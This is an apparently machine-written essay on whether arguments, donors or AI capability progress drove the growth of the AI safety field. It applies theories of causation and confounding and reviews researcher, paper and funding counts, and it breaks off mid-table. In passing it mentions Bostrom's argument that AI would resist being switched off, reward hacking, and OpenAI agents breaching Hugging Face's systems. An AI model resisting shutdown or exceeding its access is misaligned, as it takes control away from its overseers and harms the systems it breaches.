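# Ideas, money and capability progress as causes of AI safety's growth

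## What grew, and the three causes proposed for it

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Around 2000, only a handful of people did such work. As of late 2026, the field has its own institutes and charitable funders, teams inside the large AI companies, and several government bodies. Observers disagree about why it grew. Some credit the arguments that persuaded people very capable machines could be dangerous. Others credit a few rich donors who paid for the research. A third group credits progress in AI itself, which became so capable that people needed much less persuading to worry about it.

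The three proposed causes are hard to tell apart because they all grew over the same years. The literature on AI risk expanded, donations rose and AI systems improved, so anyone who favours one of these causes can match its milestones to the field's growth.

The journalist Dylan Matthews's career can show why the three causes are hard to separate. At a conference in 2015, he heard the case for worrying about AI from some of its best-known advocates, and he published an article rejecting it. Eleven years later, he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been plainly wrong. He had known the arguments all along, and a decade of AI progress had happened in between, which seems to favour progress as the cause. But he had already heard in those arguments what such progress would mean, and he now works for Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation that funds the field.

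### What counts as AI safety

People in the field disagree about its boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the broadest definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. They find this definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. It would include work on biased hiring software, which most people place under AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned mainly with harms that AI already does. The narrower definition given at the start, which stresses severe harm and advanced systems, fits the field whose growth is in dispute.

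The field's label has changed over time. David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make worry about human extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly worked. His fellow research director at the institute used "AI safety" for himself but not "AI existential safety", a phrase others had popularised to stop the original term being diluted. By 2021 "alignment", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was the more popular term for technical work on extinction risk. "Safety" has since moved back towards its older sense, and some institutions now prefer "AI security".

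Some of any rise in the number of "AI safety" papers after 2015 may be older work on reliability under a new name. The field's actual scope also widened. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it took in technical governance and system safety after critics complained that its ties to one intellectual circle had made it ideologically uniform.

### Four things that grew

"The field grew" can mean at least four things:

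- more researchers, meaning people who do the work for a living;
- more funding, from donors, companies or governments;
- more public and political attention;
- more acceptance among AI scientists, meaning that more of them treat the concern as legitimate, whether or not they work on it.

These need not share a main cause. Donors can produce researchers fairly directly by paying for fellowships, but it is harder to see how a grant would change the mind of a senior scientist with a secure post. A striking product or a good argument might do that.

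Attention can jump while the message hardly changes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres in early 2026 and people angry about electricity bills were receptive to criticism of the industry. He adds that opinion can also cascade, as people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it. This is one journalist's interpretation after the event, and view counts depend on a platform's algorithm as well as on readers. But none of the three usual causes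 obviously grew sixteenfold between the two posts, and the anger over data centres came more from the industry's construction boom than from what its models could do.

Acceptance of AI safety has grown less evenly. In a 2016 survey, before chatbots were impressive, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Yet *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described a nascent community that held workshops at the large AI conferences but had no independent conference, and whose fears were still debated. Researchers could therefore see a significant chance of disaster without regarding its prevention as an established research subject.

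### Dates, organisations and donors

The idea that advanced AI could be dangerous is older than the field of AI safety. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that the result might be human extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) treats such writing as speculation and dates the start of more rigorous work to the 2000s. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

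Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that only about twenty people near San Francisco were worried about AI risk in 2009, though many more commented on the relevant blogs.

The deep learning breakthrough came in 2012. New hardware let neural networks, an old technique loosely inspired by the brain, run at large scale, and within a few years they were recognising images, playing Atari games at human level and beating a world champion at Go. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book.

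Between 2015 and 2017 the field gained institutions and its first large grants. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the opening of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, and the Asilomar conference of January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it turned the philosophers' concerns into five technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

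Much of the money in those years came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its members gave to malaria prevention and farm animal welfare before many of them took up AI, and the causes still compete within the movement. Its largest institutional ally was Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes, including AI safety.

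OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It was trained to predict the next word of a text, but with a suitable prompt it could add numbers, summarise articles or answer questions, and this generality made older talk of general-purpose AI seem less remote. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund made a short burst of grants before collapsing with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Later that year the British government created its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced its own institute at about the same time.

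By 2026 the field was too large for one person to know everyone in it. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) maps about 115 organisations, sorted into researchers, funders, policy institutes, training programmes, companies, community groups and government bodies. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Signing it was a weaker commitment than endorsing the whole case for catastrophe, but few people at the top of the industry would have signed it ten years earlier. By October donors worried about AI were also spending on American elections, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

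Much of the funding now depends on the AI industry's own wealth. The non-profit Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators OpenAI brought in after its agents breached the systems of the software company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next round of such money depends on what AI companies are worth (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price according to Pollard (2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety, since charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) counts AI company employees and the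 OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that the fortunes of two older donors, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also depend heavily on AI.

### Three explanations

The *ideas explanation* is that the field grew mainly because its arguments persuaded people. Its strongest form starts from the order of events. The arguments existed when there was almost no money and no impressive AI, and they drew in the first researchers and donors. Later they helped everyone else understand what they were seeing, since a capable chatbot does not by itself suggest human extinction. Grace comes close to holding this view. She recalls a debate at an effective altruist gathering in 2013 in which speakers for global poverty, animal welfare and extinction risk competed for the audience, and the audience shifted on balance towards extinction risk. No AI product had prompted that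 shift. Her main aim, though, is to rebut the belief that AI executives invented the danger to advertise their products. That belief is wrong, because she was arguing about AI risk in 2009, before any of today's prominent AI companies existed. Her early interest doesn't explain the field's later growth, though, since an old and sincere idea can still spread mostly for other reasons.

According to the *money explanation*, the field grew mainly because a few donors paid for it. Many sound arguments never become a profession because nobody is paid to work on them. In the mid-2010s the people worried about AI had no customers and little academic standing, and a small number of donors funded salaries, institutes and a way into the field for students. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It was inviting other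 rich people to give through it when it said this, so it had a strong reason to rate its own role highly. But critics of the field also give money a large role. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), write of "large infusions of capital" and say that FTX money helped push the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. They put at least as much weight on the web forums, career advice and prize competitions that sustained the community, some of which cost very little.

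On the *progress explanation*, the field grew mainly because AI systems became visibly more capable. Leading scientists had known the arguments for years, but most paid them little attention until the systems began doing things that scientists had not expected so soon. A sceptic whom others address as Henry states this view clearly in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI people have been right a lot*. He points out that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* spread the idea of dangerous machines decades ago. Given recent language models, he thinks it possible that the Pope and the United Nations would have issued the same warnings without an AI safety movement. He also argues that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers dislike a black box. His claim about the warnings is tentative, and he admits to knowing little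 of what the field does. One commenter who replied credits effective altruists with better-staffed government institutes, independent testing groups such as METR and training programmes such as MATS, but concedes that some of this would have happened later without them.

Some accounts combine causes. Burden et al. write that attention from *Superintelligence* and from the deep learning revolution together rallied both talent and funding, though they say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the expansion. Those who argue for a single cause also don't always disagree as much as they seem to. Grace describes how a few dozen people came to care about AI safety before 2015, Coefficient Giving how some of them came to have jobs, and Henry why popes and governments joined in during the 2020s. They could all be right about the part of the history they describe, and they disagree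 mainly when one of them uses the same cause to explain the other parts.

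## How one cause can be mistaken for another

The claim that donors caused AI safety to grow could mean that the field would be smaller without them, that donations were one of the things its growth needed, or that more money would have produced more researchers. Philosophers have built a theory of causation on each of these ideas. The theories mostly agree about simple cases but disagree when several causes work together, as probably happened here.

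### Three accounts of causation

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis started from the idea that a cause makes a difference. One event depends on an earlier one if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. On this account, to judge whether the British AI Safety Institute depended on ChatGPT, we imagine a world that matches ours until November 2022, when OpenAI does not release ChatGPT, and ask whether the government still creates the institute a year later.

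To test the effect of donations in 2023, one imagines that the money was missing but that everything before that, including the chatbots, was the same. Lewis rejects reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, such as arguing that if donations had been low in 2023, AI must have been unimpressive that year, and so few researchers would have joined the field. He gives the example of a barometer. If its reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong, and the air pressure would have been the same.

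Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before, even if the last would have happened without the first. Suppose a book persuades a donor, whose grant pays a researcher's first salary. A friend had planned to make the same case to the donor, but dropped the plan on seeing that the donor had the book. On this account, the book is a cause of the researcher's career, although the career would have happened without it. So a book or a grant can have helped to build the field even if the field would be just as large without it.

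Tracing causes through chains also leads to some odd conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to keep walking, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Similarly, a donor's bankruptcy might drive a research group to a second donor, who keeps it alive, but it would be strange to call the bankruptcy a cause of the group's survival. Lewis accepted such conclusions, while other philosophers stopped using chains to define causation.

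*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) uses the example of a house fire that investigators attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a good sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. But it was an indispensable part of one sufficient set of conditions. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of a result *P* if, for some *X* and *Y*, "*A* with *X*, or else *Y*" is necessary and sufficient for *P*, while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone.

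Let *P* be the existence of a paid profession of AI safety researchers, and let *A* be charitable money. *X* might be a set of persuasive arguments and some people able to do the work, and *Y* a route to the same result without charity, such as companies and governments hiring safety staff because their customers or voters demand it. On Mackie's analysis, to say that donors caused the profession is usually to claim that money was at least a condition of this kind, that the money was there, that the arguments and people were there too, and that the other route was absent. Hardly anyone disputes the second or third claim. The sceptic Henry in effect disputes the fourth when he says that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway. His objection is much stronger for the years after ChatGPT than for 2016, when few companies had a commercial reason to pay for such work.

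The third account starts from the idea that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains how the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward made "in the right way" precise. Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, which he writes as *do*(*x*). A low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Likewise, the number of researchers may grow fast in years of high donations even if the donations don't cause the growth.

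Woodward lists four conditions that a change must meet before it can show what causes what. Imagine a billionaire who gives to AI safety according to the result of a lottery:

- The lottery alone must decide the amount. If the billionaire adds money whenever a new AI system impresses them, the condition fails.
- The lottery must not affect researchers except through the money. A famous prize draw might attract people by its publicity, much as a placebo helps patients without any drug.
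- Nothing that affects researchers by another route may bring the lottery about. A lottery held because of ChatGPT would break this rule, since ChatGPT also moved researchers directly.
- The other causes of researchers' choices, such as the state of AI, must stay as they were.

Almost no real donation meets these four conditions, because researchers often share the donor's reasons for giving. But the change in funding need not be deliberate. If a donor's fortune collapses for reasons unrelated to AI, the resulting drop in funding comes close to meeting all four.

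Changes to ideas are harder to imagine. Removing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from history is a fairly definite change, but removing the thought that machines could be dangerous would mean removing decades of novels, films and essays, and it isn't clear what would be left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward allows physically impossible changes as long as we can work out what would follow from some well-grounded theory. Physics provides such a theory for a moon of different mass, but we have none for a culture that never imagined a dangerous machine. Claims about "the ideas" are therefore clearer when they name particular arguments, books or people.

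### Confounding and mediation

In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. A simple diagram for AI safety connects safety ideas, AI progress, money and researchers. Progress has arrows to money and to researchers, because impressive AI motivates both donors and researchers. Ideas also have arrows to both, and money has an arrow to researchers. The diagram leaves out some possible arrows, including any from safety ideas to AI progress, and a diagram for public attention or scientific acceptance would look different.

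In this diagram, progress is a *confounder* when we study the effect of money on researchers, because it is a common cause that makes the two rise together even if money has no effect. An analyst should therefore remove the influence of progress when estimating the effect of money. Money is a *mediator* when we study the effect of progress on researchers, because progress has some of its effect through money. Removing the influence of money would also remove that part of the effect being studied.

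An invented example with numbers makes this easier to see. Let *P* be progress, *M* money and *R* researchers, each measured as a distance from its average, and suppose that

*M* = *P* + *u*

*R* = 0.5*M* + 2*P* + *v*

Here *u* stands for everything else that affects donors and *v* for everything else that affects researchers. *P*, *u* and *v* are independent, and *P* and *u* each have a variance of 1. By construction, an extra unit of money adds half a unit of researchers.

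An analyst who has figures only for money and researchers would fit a line through them. The slope of that line is the covariance of *M* and *R* divided by the variance of *M*. The variance of *M* is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 from money's own effect plus 2 × 1 from progress, or 3. The slope is therefore 1.5, three times the true effect of 0.5. The extra 1 comes from progress. When money is one unit above its average, progress is on average half a unit above its own, which adds one unit of researchers.

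If the analyst adds progress to the regression, the coefficient on money falls to the correct 0.5, and progress gets a coefficient of 2. That 2 is the effect of progress with money held fixed, so it leaves out part of progress's total effect. In the invented world, a unit of progress also brings in a unit of money, which adds another 0.5, so the total effect is 2.5. The total is the right number for estimating how much smaller the field would be without the progress. Adding money's 0.5 to the 2.5 would count the researchers hired with progress-driven money twice.

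Epidemiologists make this mistake with real data. Green and Popham (2019), in *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, looked at education, occupation, income and health among 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland. In a regression that included all three social measures, the odds of poor health were 1.44 times as high for people with low education, 1.99 times as high for manual workers and 1.68 times as high for people with low incomes. Education probably affects what jobs people get, and both affect income, so the figure of 1.44, which makes education look like the least important of the three, leaves out any harm that low education does through worse jobs and lower pay.

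On that assumption about the order of causes, Green and Popham estimate comparable total effects of 2.43 for education, 2.33 for occupation and 1.68 for income. Education has moved from last place to first, although its lead over occupation is far too small to trust in a sample of this size. They also try the less plausible assumption that income comes first and education last, which gives 2.48 for income and 1.44 for education. The estimates differ only because the assumed diagram changed, since the data are the same. In the AI safety diagram, progress is like education in theirs, an early cause that works partly through a later one. A regression that includes all the causes would therefore tend to understate the effect of progress.

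Controlling for progress doesn't guarantee the right answer for money either. In a second invented world, money has no effect, and ideas, written *i*, influence both donors and researchers, so that *M* = *P* + *i* and *R* = 2.5*P* + 0.5*i* + *v*. Substituting *M* − *P* for *i* in the second equation gives *R* = 0.5*M* + 2*P* + *v*, which is the equation of the first world. If *i* varies just as *u* did, figures for progress, money and researchers would look the same in both worlds, and the analyst would again report an effect of 0.5 for money, although the true effect in this world is zero.

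The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar pair of equations to show that different causal structures can produce identical correlations. When an unmeasured factor affects both money and researchers, the regression coefficient on money mixes money's effect with that factor's influence, and data on the three variables cannot separate them (Pearl 2017, *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*). In the invented world, even a perfect measure of ideas would not help, because money there changes only when progress or ideas do. The analyst needs donations that change for some other reason. If a lottery added a unit of money, researchers would rise by 0.5 in the first world and not at all in the second.

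A real cause can also leave no correlation. Capability progress might attract donors who pay for safety research, while also raising the salaries that AI companies offer for other work. If these two effects cancelled out, progress would not change the number of safety researchers overall, even though it would still cause both hiring and departures. The effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they could plausibly cancel in part.

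### Causes that need each other

The equations above assume that effects add up, so that a dollar or a new chatbot has the same effect whatever else is going on. That is doubtful for AI safety. A worrying argument may convince few people while machines are clumsy, and a clever machine may alarm few people who have no argument for why it should. When the effect of one cause depends on the presence of another, the two *interact*. In this invented example, the numbers are researchers in the field:

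| | Without progress | With progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Without ideas** | 10 | 30 |
| **With ideas** | 20 | 100 |

The field has grown by 90 people, from 10 to 100. Without the ideas it would have only 30 people, a loss of 70. Without the progress it would have only 20, a loss of 80. An advocate of the ideas explanation could say that 78% of the growth depended on ideas, and an advocate of progress could say that 89% depended on progress. Both would be right, even though the two losses add up to 150, 60 more than the total growth. Ideas alone add 10 people and progress alone adds 20. The other 60 come only when both are present, so both losses include them.

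One way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide what a group of players earn together. It adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Ideas contribute 10 if they come first and 70 if they come second, an average of 40. Progress contributes 20 if it comes first and 80 if second, an average of 50. The shares sum to 90 because the method splits the joint 60 equally between the two causes.

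That equal split is a convention about fairness, and the field's history doesn't support it. The rule gives both orders the same weight, although in AI safety the arguments came first. Following the actual order would give ideas 10 and progress 80. The calculation also needs all four numbers in the table, and two of them have to be imagined. The other two have rough historical values, from the small field of about 2009, which had arguments without impressive AI, and the large field of 2026, which has both.

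The shares also depend on how the causes are counted. Suppose that progress in the example needed both faster chips and better algorithms, and that neither did anything for the field without the other. Counting chips and algorithms as separate causes gives three players, each with a Shapley value of 30. The share for ideas falls from 40 to 30, although the facts are the same. Someone who wanted to make ideas look important could split them into philosophy and technical work in the same way.

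In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) objected to assigning shares to interacting causes at all. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who built more of the wall by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his surroundings. His objection also applies to Shapley values, though he was not writing about them. An averaging rule can always produce one number for the mortar and another for the bricks, even though neither man built a separate part of the wall.

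Scientists had tried to get round the problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population went with variation in genes, and how much with variation in environment. Lewontin replied that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. The table above shows why. Suppose ideas and progress work in exactly the same way in two sets of countries. In the first set, every country has the ideas but only some have capable AI, so their safety fields have either 20 people or 100, and all the variation comes from progress. In the second, every country has capable AI but only some have the ideas, so their fields have either 30 people or 100, and all the variation comes from ideas.

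In a statistical study of AI safety's growth after about 2015, capability progress would account for much of the variation from year to year, because AI systems changed enormously while the main arguments were already in print. This would be true even if progress would have achieved little without the arguments. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment for one trait of one organism, though one of them may explain more of the variation in a population. The growth of AI safety happened once, so it is more like the single organism. A Shapley value may still be useful to two funders who want an agreed way to share credit, but it is a poor measure of how much each cause contributed to the field's growth.

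### Causes that could replace each other

When two causes interact, removing either one loses more than one expects. When they *overdetermine* an outcome, removing either one loses less. Suppose the field would have had 100 researchers with money alone, with progress alone, or with both. Removing either one would then make no difference, and a careless analyst would conclude that neither mattered. Mackie describes lightning striking a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the same place. He says that people would hesitate to call either one the cause of the fire, and that ordinary language has no clear rule for such cases. Lewis left them out of his theory because he had no firm opinion about them.

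In history, a cause more often has a backup that would have produced the same effect without it. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins. The first shoots a dictator, and the second, who was also taking aim, sees this and holds fire. The first assassin killed the dictator, but the dictator would have died anyway. A foundation that pays for a new institute may be in the same position if another foundation had already read the proposal and liked it. Its grant would then have created the institute without making the field any larger than it would otherwise have been.

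Geneticists meet this problem when a second gene takes over the function of one they have switched off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can keep the backup gene inactive and then vary the first. Historians cannot switch off a second donor, but they can look for periods when none existed. A grant made when only a handful of rich people cared about AI risk is more likely to have made a difference than a similar grant in 2026, when many funders compete for good projects.

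A cause may affect when something happens even if something else would have brought it about later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thinks common sense accepts that the rain caused the delay but not that it caused the fire. Much of the disagreement over money may likewise be about whether it caused the field to exist or only to appear sooner. The commenter who answered Henry conceded that some of what effective altruists built would have appeared later without them. If so, donors caused the field to exist by, say, 2018, but perhaps it would have come to exist eventually without them. The earlier start would still be important if safety research is more useful before very capable systems arrive than afterwards.

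### Triggers, background conditions and "the main cause"

People usually call the short circuit the cause of a fire and treat the flammable material as background. In AI safety, ChatGPT looks like the short circuit, because the arguments had existed for years and public and political attention grew soon after its release. Such a trigger is the last necessary condition to arrive. In the table of ideas and progress, the cause that comes second adds at least 70 people, compared with at most 20 for the one that comes first. If capable AI had appeared before anyone had thought about its dangers, the same growth might have followed a book, and people would now call the book the cause.

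Mackie thought the choice between a cause and a background condition is largely arbitrary, though nobody can treat one thing as both at once. The choice depends on what he called the causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Suppose a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now and did not have it before. It cannot explain why he has cancer when other men with the same exposure do not, but some feature of his constitution might.

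So the main cause of AI safety's growth depends on the comparison someone has in mind:

- Why did governments take up the subject in 2023 and not in 2013? The main arguments were available in both years, so the answer is more likely to involve progress.
- Why did some people respond to capable AI by worrying about loss of human control, and not only about jobs or biased software? Everyone saw the same systems, so the answer is more likely to involve ideas.
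- Why did people who were already worried in 2016 get salaries, when they might have gone on writing blog posts in the evenings? They had the arguments already, so money is a good candidate.

Advocates of each explanation can choose the comparison that suits it. Lewis refused to rank causes. He observed that people single out whatever is unusual, whatever someone could control, or whatever they approve or disapprove of, and he called this "invidious discrimination". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, flowers die while their owner is on holiday, and people blame the gardener for not watering them but not the Queen, who didn't water them either, because nobody expected her to. A private donor who pays for research on human extinction is unusual, and so attracts more notice than the students who were ready to work on the subject, though the donor could have done little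 without them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer takes causal claims to have four parts: one thing happening *rather than* another caused a second thing to happen *rather than* another. Suppose a woman steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop with nothing made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. Both statements are true once the alternatives are spelled out. The claim that donors caused the field to grow also needs a stated alternative. If the donors had not given to AI safety, they might have spent the money on malaria nets, or other donors might have taken their place, and the size of the field would differ between the two cases.

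### What would tell each pair apart

The effects of money and progress are easier to tell apart when only one of them changes. Suppose a donor's unrelated business fails while AI systems keep improving. If safety researchers then leave the field for lack of pay, money was keeping them there in a way that progress alone could not. If they quickly find other employers, demand for their work no longer depended on that donor. The opposite test is possible when a surprising new AI system appears after grantmakers have fixed their budgets for the year. Applications to training programmes could rise within weeks, but the number of paid places would stay the same until donors responded. The number of applicants is therefore better evidence of progress's direct effect, and the number of paid places is better evidence of money's.

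The effects of ideas and money are easiest to tell apart in people who had one without the other. A professor with a secure post who reads an argument and takes up AI safety without a grant is evidence for ideas. So are the first donors, since nobody paid them to care. Evidence for money would come from comparing two groups of students who found the arguments equally convincing, only one of which received fellowships. If far more of the funded students were working in the field five years later, money made the difference between agreeing with the arguments and acting on them. The comparison would be most reliable if some applicants received fellowships by lottery, because selectors otherwise choose the people most likely to stay in the field anyway.

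Ideas and progress are the hardest pair to separate. Dylan Matthews changed his mind over a decade of AI progress, so his responses to the arguments before and after it can be compared, but not with how he would have reacted to that progress if he had never heard them. Testing the effect of the arguments would require people who watched AI improve without hearing the case for worrying about it. If they feared for their jobs but gave no thought to losing control of machines, the arguments were shaping how others saw the progress. If many of them came to worry about losing control on their own, the field's literature mattered less. As Henry's point about films suggests, even this comparison would be imperfect, because most adults have at least heard of *The Terminator*.

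## Evidence from dates and counts of researchers

Arguments about why AI safety grew often rely on dates. A surge in hiring might be attributed to capability progress if it followed the release of a famous chatbot, or to money if it followed a large gift. Checking such claims requires yearly figures for the field's size, but nobody has kept a continuous record. Researchers have counted people, papers and dollars separately, years apart and under different rules.

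### People

The most detailed headcounts come from Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed the organisations he could find and estimated how many researchers each had, using staff pages, LinkedIn, publications and conversations with people who worked there. He counted only full-time work on reducing existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes research on biased software or self-driving cars. He estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and about 100 people in governance, policy and similar work. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) reworked his numbers and got a range almost as wide, from 110 to 552.

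McAleese repeated the count in 2025 and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. The new lists again consisted mostly of organisations known for safety work. A researcher at the Centre for Human-Compatible AI objected that they missed academics who do the same research without calling it AI safety. He also said his centre had about 18 technical people, not the 10 listed.

McAleese also drew curves of the field's growth, which are much weaker evidence than his totals. He had no staff numbers for past years, so he estimated them from organisations' founding dates. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero to its present size, and in 2025 he assumed that each had always been its present size. His 2022 list of founding dates has 18 entries and 237 researchers. Under the first assumption, about 40 of those researchers were in the field in 2017,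 and the field grew sixfold in five years. Under the second, 110 were already there, and the field little more than doubled.

An estimate made at the time suggests both rules can start too high. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put Google DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. For that year, the straight-line rule gives DeepMind 8 and the constant-size rule 20.

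Combining different people's estimates is also risky. McAleese quotes figures of about 30 technical researchers in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Adding his own estimate of 277 for 2022 makes the field seem to triple in a year. But Benjamin Todd, who gave the 2017 figure, counted only about 100 in 2022, so much of the apparent jump may come from switching to a different person's count.

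### Papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. This fairly narrow category includes misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems, but not fairness, truthfulness or general reliability.

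The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader category. In *How we define AI safety*, ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in the real world, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. Staff labelled a sample of articles by this definition, and ETO then built a classifier to apply it to English-language AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022. Prominent fast-growing clusters included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a system learns from). Many people in AI safety would assign the first two to AI ethics.

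### Money

AI Impacts added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. Some of the later increase came from researchers leaving lightly funded non-profits for OpenAI, where each could cost about ten times as much. These moves raised total spending without adding anyone to the field.

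McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024, which is more than McAleese's total for all funders. The two figures measure different things, since Coefficient Giving includes security and field-building and counts money when it is committed, while McAleese worked largely from published grants.

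Published grant data are a poor guide to recent funding. Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, in July 2026, but the grant was still missing from its public database in November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the grantmaking platform Manifund. Gaps like this can make a funding trend appear to change direction when it hasn't. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) first reported that effective altruist grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, then withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied missing figures.

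Manifund's table of funders adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, but some of this money is counted twice because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving's figures, which follow one definition, show spending doubling from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Combining McAleese's figure for 2024 with Manifund's for 2025 would instead show a fivefold rise.

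### The figures beside the milestones

The table puts the three kinds of count beside some well-known advances in AI. Only the column for conference papers uses one method throughout.

| Year | AI milestone | Technical researchers | Yearly spending or giving | Safety papers at three conferences (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | | $1.75m | |
| 2015 | | | $3.28m | |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | | $6.56m | |
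| 2017 | | about 30 | $10.5m (forecast) | |
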